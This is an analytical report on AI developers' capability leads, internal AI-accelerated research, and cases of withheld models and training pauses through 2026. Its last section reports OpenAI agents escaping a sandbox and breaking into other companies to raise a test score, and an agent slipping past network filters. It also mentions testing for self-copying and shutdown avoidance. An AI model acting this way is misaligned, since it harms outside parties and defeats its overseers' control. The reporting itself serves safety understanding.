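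Developers that sell access can look for suspicious patterns of queries, block accounts and check who their customers are. They can also hide a model's reasoning, or show only a summary of it, as OpenAI did with o1. These measures inconvenience honest customers, some of whom want to see the reasoning so they can check it. Not releasing the model works better, but the company then loses all the revenue from it.

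### Open and stolen weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and modify it. This ends their lead over everyone with enough chips to run the model, and they can't take the weights back. A developer can keep some of its lead by publishing a model weaker than its best. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. The open model scored about nine points lower in Epoch AI's index.

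Competitors can also catch up by stealing a model's weights, which are just a file. GPT-3's 175 billion weights would take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anybody to download.

Stealing a model's weights doesn't automatically teach the thief how to build the next model, so a leader that keeps developing new models can get ahead again. This doesn't help a leader that has paused because its latest model is dangerous, since the thief already has that model. A company can guard against theft by keeping the weights on isolated machines and letting very few people or programs access them, but this slows everyday research, including the safety research that the pause is for.

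### Gaps between models in 2025 and 2026

Open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and measured the time back to the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than it.

The estimated gap depends a lot on what "clearly better" means. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model's score must be strictly higher instead, the gap grows to six months. The gap in index points was eight, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

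The strongest open model that spring, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind.

The leading American companies were much closer together. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 155.1. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so all four companies were within about two and a half months of one another. The margins of error overlapped, so their order is uncertain. Gaps can also close quickly. Measured against the index's trend, Google went from about seven months behind to slightly ahead in May 2024 alone.

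Epoch AI found that the gap between the United States and China averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, more closely. It used nine benchmarks in five areas, two of which had questions that were not public, and it committed to the whole set before seeing any results. CAISI treated the models like students sitting an exam and estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, so that

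chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

CAISI scored models on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report implied a gap of about two months. DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on a university mathematics contest. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

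Open models often do worse on private tests, and Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to public ones. Heavy distillation could produce a similar pattern if the teacher model's answers mostly covered familiar kinds of questions. The test results therefore don't show how much distillation contributes.

| Gap | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Among four leading US companies | April 2026 | Within about 2.5 months |
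| Open models behind closed ones | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open models behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Chinese models behind US ones | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier | April 2026 | 8 months on CAISI's tests, 2 on DeepSeek's |

Later reports from 2026 differ on the gap between American and Chinese models. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the year before. A percentage of a test score can't be converted into a number of months, though. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on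 distillation took effect.

A small average gap can also hide a large gap in a dangerous skill. Bloomberg's analysts thought China was catching up partly because of models from Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 in July. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by two government institutes, found K3 significantly weaker at cyberattack tasks than the newest frontier models.

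Greenblatt's version of Plan C assumes that a leading company has two to nine months for safety work. On these figures, a company acting alone would have two or three months at best. The American companies together might have four to nine, if they could all agree to stop and China was the nearest competitor outside the agreement.

### How the gap would change during a pause

All of these gaps were measured while the leaders were still advancing. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that a plan for American companies to slow down depends on what the gap would be if they did. They divide Chinese progress into a domestic part, from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, training tasks bought from American suppliers,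 and the use of American models as research assistants.

A simple calculation shows why the division matters:

usable lead = gap in months ÷ speed of the follower during the pause,

where a speed of 1 means that the follower covers the ground as fast as the leader did. With a gap of seven months and a speed of 1, the follower catches up in seven months. If half its speed came from the leader's newest models and the leader cuts off access to them, its speed falls to 0.5 and it needs 14 months. If AI tools have meanwhile doubled the speed of its research, it needs only three and a half.

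A leader that stops training but keeps selling its current model doesn't get the full benefit, because followers can still distill that model until they match it. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable. Espionage and smuggling are harder for a company to stop alone, and the return of Chinese researchers from American companies is harder still.

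### Two proofs released four hours apart

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a 47-year-old conjecture in theoretical computer science. The result means that certain polynomials can't be computed with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. The releases came about four hours apart, according to the Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026). An internal research version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof. Anyone judging by release times would conclude that the two companies were level.

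But a release time mostly shows when a company decided to publish. If Anthropic's model had found its proof in early October and OpenAI's had found one the day before release, Anthropic would have been more than six weeks ahead, but the public would still have seen a gap of four hours. OpenAI could also have found its proof first and kept it private until Anthropic published.

If each company had been equally likely to publish at any moment in the same month, the chance of their publishing within four hours of each other would have been about 1%. It seems more likely that one release prompted the other, or that both companies had heard rumours. However, companies publish so many results that some coincidences are to be expected, and people are more likely to remember releases that came close together.

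Neither company is likely to have copied the other's proof after its release. OpenAI's paper came with a version that a computer can check, and the four hours between the releases is very little time to produce both. According to 张, the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. miho (2026) describes the companies' work as independent in a Czech news item, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. So both companies had models capable of the result by late November. We would learn far more about the gap from knowing when each company first had such a model and how much computing and human help the model needed.

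### Secrecy and the size of one's own lead

When Google and OpenAI published most of their work, each could see roughly where the other stood, though not always reliably, since DeepMind said nothing about Gopher for a year. Now a company has to judge its competitors by their released models, their chip purchases, and what new recruits let slip. Released models show only the minimum a competitor can do, because leading companies don't always release their best systems. Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the gap between closed and open models for this reason.

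Secrecy can therefore lengthen a lead but shorten the pause that a cautious company is willing to take. Suppose that when everyone publishes, Alder knows its lead is between three and five months, so it can pause for three months with no risk of Birch overtaking it. If everyone becomes secretive, Alder's lead grows to seven months on average, but Alder knows only that it is somewhere between two and twelve months. It can then pause for only two months without risking being overtaken.

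If Alder will accept a one-in-four chance of being overtaken, and every length in the range is equally likely, secrecy helps after all, because it lets Alder pause for four and a half months instead of the three and a half possible when everyone publishes. The acceptable risk depends on what Birch would do with the lead, which Alder also has to guess.

Companies could reduce this uncertainty without giving away their methods by letting the same outside evaluator measure progress at each company. METR has assessed the pace of research inside Anthropic, but comparing two companies would require similar access to both, and each would have to trust the evaluator not to reveal too much to the other.

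## Leading through internal use of unreleased models

Google's chatbots and DeepMind's game-playing systems mostly show how a research leader can fail to get its work into wide use. A supporter of spending a lead on safety can reply that the plan needs a careful developer to be first with AI that speeds up AI research. That doesn't require wide use, because the developer can use such a model in its own laboratory without releasing it.

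Suppose Alder trains a model that can write research software and run experiments. Alder's researchers get more done each month, so they finish the next model sooner, and that model helps them even more. Birch has no such model and falls further behind, even if it has ten times as many customers. The chatbot that Google's staff used internally did little to help them build the next one, so on this argument Google's history is a poor guide to this case.

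The reply doesn't account for every historical case. Google lost its capability lead to GPT-3 before OpenAI had a popular product, because OpenAI trained a much larger model. A developer can still lose its lead this way if a competitor makes a better bet on what to build. Unlike in 2020, though, some models could do a substantial amount of AI research by 2026.

Leading companies do have stronger models than the ones they sell. An internal version of Claude produced Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, for example. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that companies can also run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary customer. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

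### What Claude does inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how it uses its own models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's stock-market filing put the share at over 90% in September.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates how much productivity rose, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the eightfold increase would still imply that each researcher's total output more than doubled, if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

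Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also tried to measure the rest. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it proposed publishing how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic measured the first of these. The company collected about 15,000 tasks from July 2026 work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

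By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

The system that produced these ratings is the same kind of system being rated, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the much bigger part of the work that people and Claude do together.

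Claude is best at tasks with a clear score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a 4x speed-up.

A model's ability to choose what to try next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad choice, and had various models suggest what to do instead. A Claude judge that was given the outcome of each session rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time. This doesn't show that the model has better judgement overall, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly.

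### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether all this speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models.

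METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, rose before and after October 2025.

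| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons why the last figure is lower. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

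Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic had made one sudden jump, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept to its old pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits the scores quite well. The difference between a jump and a faster pace matters for how long leads last, because a jump moves a developer forward once, while a faster pace changes how much time every later gap represents.

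METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Globaia, which summarised the findings, adds that the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

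Readers can't check most of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers are uncertain too.

Anthropic's statements from earlier in the year show the same uncertainty. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*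 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold in the company's safety policy. So a developer with all its own data can still be unsure how fast it is moving, and it has to guess about its competitors.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

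Models improve because developers use more compute to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to account for half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. If methods used to account for two-thirds of the progress, they have to improve only 2.5 times as fast.

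Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In the simple model that Cotra uses,

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(research labour × compute for experiments).

With the same compute, tripling the rate of research takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for a speedup of two to three times, which would take four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labour.

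Other estimates of the labour speed-up that would double overall progress vary a lot. The figures below for the AI Futures Project and Anthropic are interpretations from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

| Source of the estimate | Labour speed-up that would double progress |
|---|---|
| Redwood Research | About 5 times |
| AI Futures Project | About 8 times |
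| Cotra | About 10 times |
| Anthropic, earlier in 2026 | About 40 times |

Anthropic's researchers said in March that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. By the autumn, staff were informally reporting about 12 times as much. By Redwood's figure, a 12-fold increase in output would be more than enough to double progress, but by Anthropic's earlier figure it would fall well short of doubling it.

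We have good reasons to distrust what people report about their own productivity. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without, but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better judges of their own speed. In a later survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that respondents typically said AI made them three times as fast, but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) also reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and judged it weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

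Tests of the models don't fully solve this problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR had already found that Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR's tests could detect.

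### Another explanation for the speed-up

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that AI assistance explains the change in Anthropic's pace. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. nostalgebraist argues that almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's scores did not accelerate similarly until late 2025, when they began rising about twice as fast.

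Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration that year. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI did, a year or more later. If so, METR measured a follower catching up by using a method that a competitor had shown to work, and the leader's private model had little to do with it.

METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed a lot to the speed-up in late 2025. It thinks they no longer explain most of it, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons. On the public evidence, nostalgebraist's explanation is plausible for the start of the acceleration. It is less convincing for the autumn of 2026, since METR's staff had seen the internal data and many of them hadn't expected to find much acceleration. Greenblatt, who hadn't seen the data, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according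 to Mowshowitz.

### What faster research does to a six-month lead

Suppose Alder is six months ahead of Birch at the old pace of progress. The table shows their positions after another six months and how long Alder could then pause before Birch caught up.

| Who speeds up | Gap, in months of old-pace progress | Usable lead, in calendar months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | 6 | 6 |
| Both double their pace at once | 6 | 3 |
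| Only Alder doubles its pace | 12 | 12 |
| Alder doubles now, Birch six months later | 12 | 6 |

If both companies double their pace, Birch is still six months' worth of work behind, but it can now do that work in three months. If only Alder doubles its pace, it makes twelve months' progress in the next six months while Birch makes six, so the gap grows from six months' worth of work to twelve.

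The last row may be the most realistic version of the argument for internal use. If a company speeds up when its own models become good enough to help, Birch will speed up when it reaches Alder's current level, and then follow the same path six months behind. Alder's advantage in capability has doubled, which could matter a great deal if its model can do things that Birch's can't, but Alder has no more time to spend on safety than it had before.

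Releasing the model could reduce Alder's usable lead to three months, because both companies speed up at once if Birch's engineers can buy access to it. Contracts can forbid competitors from training on a model's answers, but it's harder to stop their engineers from using the model for everyday programming.

Both companies speeding up fits the evidence much better than Anthropic speeding up alone. On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI had already doubled its pace in 2024. In early 2026, Greenblatt estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that AI was making research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If Anthropic alone had doubled its pace in October 2025, by October 2026 it would have gained on OpenAI by a year's worth of progress at the old pace, or about 15 points on Epoch AI's index. But OpenAI's best public model still led that index in the summer, and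 in September the two companies' best models scored the same on Artificial Analysis' index. Anthropic may have started slightly behind, and either company may have had a much stronger model in private, but a gap that large would be surprising.

dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before the acceleration. At the new pace, a competitor can close a five-point gap in about two months instead of four.

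Faster research could also make each month of a pause more useful. If AI doubled the pace of safety research too, Alder could do six months of old-pace safety work in its three remaining months. An experiment that Anthropic described in April 2026 gives some evidence that AI could help with this work. It tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as people may have to do with AI more capable than they are. The researchers scored each method by how much it narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while a group of Claude agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

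But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Much of safety research lacks a clear score, so it may speed up less than the work of making models more capable. In that case, safety would have fallen further behind by the time a pause of a given number of calendar months began.

### Customers and investors pay for the compute

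A company can't rely on internal use alone for long, because it has to pay for chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a cycle in which better models bring in revenue, which pays for the compute to build even better models. A company that leads in research but has few customers may eventually be unable to afford the experiments that keep it ahead.

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) shows how expensive staying ahead has become. Anthropic's operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.5 billion in the third. Revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, so an operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. The company mainly blamed compute bought on short-term contracts, which costs significantly more than under its multi-year deals. The loss also included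 $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, which required no cash that quarter.

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on much more growth. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the quarter before, which may be a sign that competition is affecting what Anthropic can charge.

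AI that does research makes compute more important in one respect, because each researcher can now think of and run many more experiments. In Cotra's simple model, a company that lost half its compute for experiments would find better methods about 29% more slowly, and would need twice as much research labour to make up for it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings rule out the view that a compute shortage would prevent even a doubling of the pace of research, but still considers it plausible that a shortage will slow research later.

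The money can come from sources other than AI customers. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising revenue, and investors will sometimes pay for research alone. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion within a year without selling a product. But that sum would have covered only about two weeks of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026.

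Money is much less of an obstacle to a short pause. Anthropic had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including an unused credit line. Six months without any revenue would cost it about $34 billion at the third-quarter rate, less than a quarter of what it had available. In practice it would keep selling its existing models, and it could use some of the chips reserved for training to serve customers or do safety research. Investors might still lose confidence, which a company with such large commitments depends on. But a developer in Anthropic's position could afford to pause for longer than its usable lead is likely to last, though not to keep its best models to itself for several years while competitors sold theirs.

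## Times when a developer held a model back

A developer that is able to pause may still choose not to. Since 2019 OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back finished models, and in 2026 OpenAI twice stopped some of its training. These cases show how long developers were willing to wait, what they did with the time, and whether competitors caught up in the meantime.

### Delaying release and delaying training

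Suppose Alder is six months ahead of Birch and finishes a model that worries it. If Alder delays the model's public release for four months but continues training the next one, it stays six months ahead. Its lead may grow, because Birch can't distil the model and Alder's own staff can use it. However, Alder loses customers and revenue during the delay. If it instead stops training for four months, it can keep selling its existing models, but its lead shrinks to two months.

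Keeping a model from the public prevents outsiders from misusing it, but the model could still break out of a test environment or sabotage research, because the company is still running it. People who want a developer to spend its lead near the dangerous stage mostly fear what could happen inside the company, so their plan requires the developer to slow or stop training.

### GPT-2's staged release

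In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a version with 124 million parameters, less than a tenth of the full size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019). OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that releasing the model in stages left time to weigh the risks and benefits as the models got bigger.

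OpenAI and its partners learned a fair amount in those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model. The average was 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. The small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that they could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but thought a reliable detector would need 99.9%. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused the smaller versions.

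By August, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's. OpenAI's lead in model size had lasted about six months and ended before OpenAI released the full model.

Copying GPT-2 took little money or experience. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students at Brown University who had never worked on language models trained a copy of the full model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The students published their weights before OpenAI published its own, arguing that many other people could do the same.

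Some people followed OpenAI's example. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would release his own copy of GPT-2 on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He then decided against it. In *Addendum*, he wrote that his copy was weaker than the original, but he worried that it might still save someone some of the computing needed to build a better model. The company Hugging Face and a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also held back their largest models. But another group released a full-sized copy, and that one release was enough to make the model public.

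Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academics to OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was looking for publicity. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI then and later co-founded Anthropic, revisited the decision in an essay that Willison (2024) quotes in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark thinks forecasts of AI risks tend to come true eventually, but people are bad at judging when, on what scale and how severely. By 2024 anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

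The staged release did not slow OpenAI's own research. It published GPT-3 six months after releasing the full GPT-2.

### The seven months before GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements, partly because it feared that releasing the model would make competitors race and lower their safety standards. OpenAI called this "acceleration risk".

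Some of the testing clearly changed GPT-4. When a tester asked how to kill the most people with one dollar, an early version offered suggestions, and the released version refused. The Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and found it ineffective at this. But the testers couldn't fine-tune the model. They also never had access to the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills, so even after seven months nobody outside OpenAI had run this test on the model the public got.

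OpenAI also asked expert forecasters how it could reduce acceleration risk. They predicted that waiting another six months would help, as would a quieter launch, but OpenAI didn't wait. It had already released ChatGPT, built on an older model, halfway through the original delay. That release started the kind of race that the delay was partly meant to prevent.

In hindsight, OpenAI could probably have waited the extra six months without losing its lead. Anthropic's Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public model when it came out in March 2024, according to Perrigo's Time profile *Inside Anthropic*. That was a year after GPT-4's release and 19 months after OpenAI had finished training it. Competitors might have taken even longer if they hadn't seen from GPT-4 what was possible. But OpenAI could not have known in early 2023 that it had so much time, and Google had just declared its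 "code red".

### Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022

Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Amodei said in a 2026 podcast, reported by NDTV, that Anthropic had worried about setting off an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI systems safely. Once ChatGPT had started one, Anthropic saw less reason to wait.

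Critics can argue that holding Claude back lost Anthropic an early market and slowed nobody down, since the race began anyway. Perrigo writes that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei agrees that it was expensive and that Anthropic "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". Some people in AI safety have also speculated, without public evidence, that OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT because its staff had heard about Claude. If they are right, keeping Claude private may not have delayed the race at all.

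Amodei thinks "probably the world gained a few months" from Anthropic's wait. A popular chatbot from Anthropic in August or September 2022 would probably have alarmed Google and attracted investors much as ChatGPT did when OpenAI released it in November, so the gain can't have been much more than three months. The race had already started by the second half of Anthropic's wait, from November to March.

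Both arguments depend on how popular Claude would have been. If it would have been as popular as ChatGPT, holding it back cost Anthropic a fortune and delayed the race by about three months. If people would have ignored it, or if a 50-person company couldn't have served millions of users, Anthropic lost little money and barely delayed the race. It's harder to believe that holding Claude back cost Anthropic billions but didn't affect when the race began, unless OpenAI was already rushing because of Claude.

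Anthropic may not have had a capability lead, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 the same summer. Amodei said that "a couple of other companies" could also see how powerful these models were. Anthropic did give up the chance to be first with a product, but it gained a reputation for caution, which Perrigo says gave Amodei more credibility with many people in AI safety. Anthropic lost the consumer market, but its revenue later passed OpenAI's. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

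### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Criminals could have used the same ability to break into computers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) explained that Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco were among the first companies to get access, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own products.

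Mythos Preview was broadly better than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Anthropic announced no plan to sell Mythos Preview. But on 9 June the company released two public successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to mythos.one, a website about the models. Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5 for trusted organisations.

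Anthropic planned this delay much better than Google planned the one with its chatbots. Anthropic had a specific danger in mind and gave the extra time to the people who could reduce it. But two months is a short time to repair the world's software, and many organisations are slow to install updates.

Anthropic still seems to have been ahead when the wait ended, since Fable 5 easily beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Artificial Analysis' most heavily weighted test. OpenAI was not far behind in cybersecurity, though. On 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached "critical" cyber capability, the top level in its safety framework. If it had, software companies had about four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the arrival of a second model that might be as dangerous.

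The restriction did not slow Anthropic's research, because its staff kept using Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave up two months of sales but kept its capability lead, and may have extended it. The restriction therefore did little to reduce the risk from AI that speeds up AI research.

### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026 affected training. On 21 July the company disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A day earlier, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) had described how the company paused its staff's access to an unreleased model because of failures that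 its tests had missed.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. During the pause, OpenAI isolated its research computers more strictly from the internet, tested them with simulated attacks, and extended its monitoring of what models do during training.

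The new monitoring may set OpenAI back more than the pause did. It uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so a fixed budget now covers about 17% less of that work, equivalent to losing about two months of work a year. OpenAI can buy more chips to make up the difference, but so can its competitors.

Anthropic did not join the pause. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. OpenAI released Astra two days later, about two weeks after announcing that it had slowed down.

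The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot, although it was meant to have only a stored copy of the web. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later, according to the Chinese newspaper Beijing Business Today. OpenAI ended that run permanently. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company then stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running.

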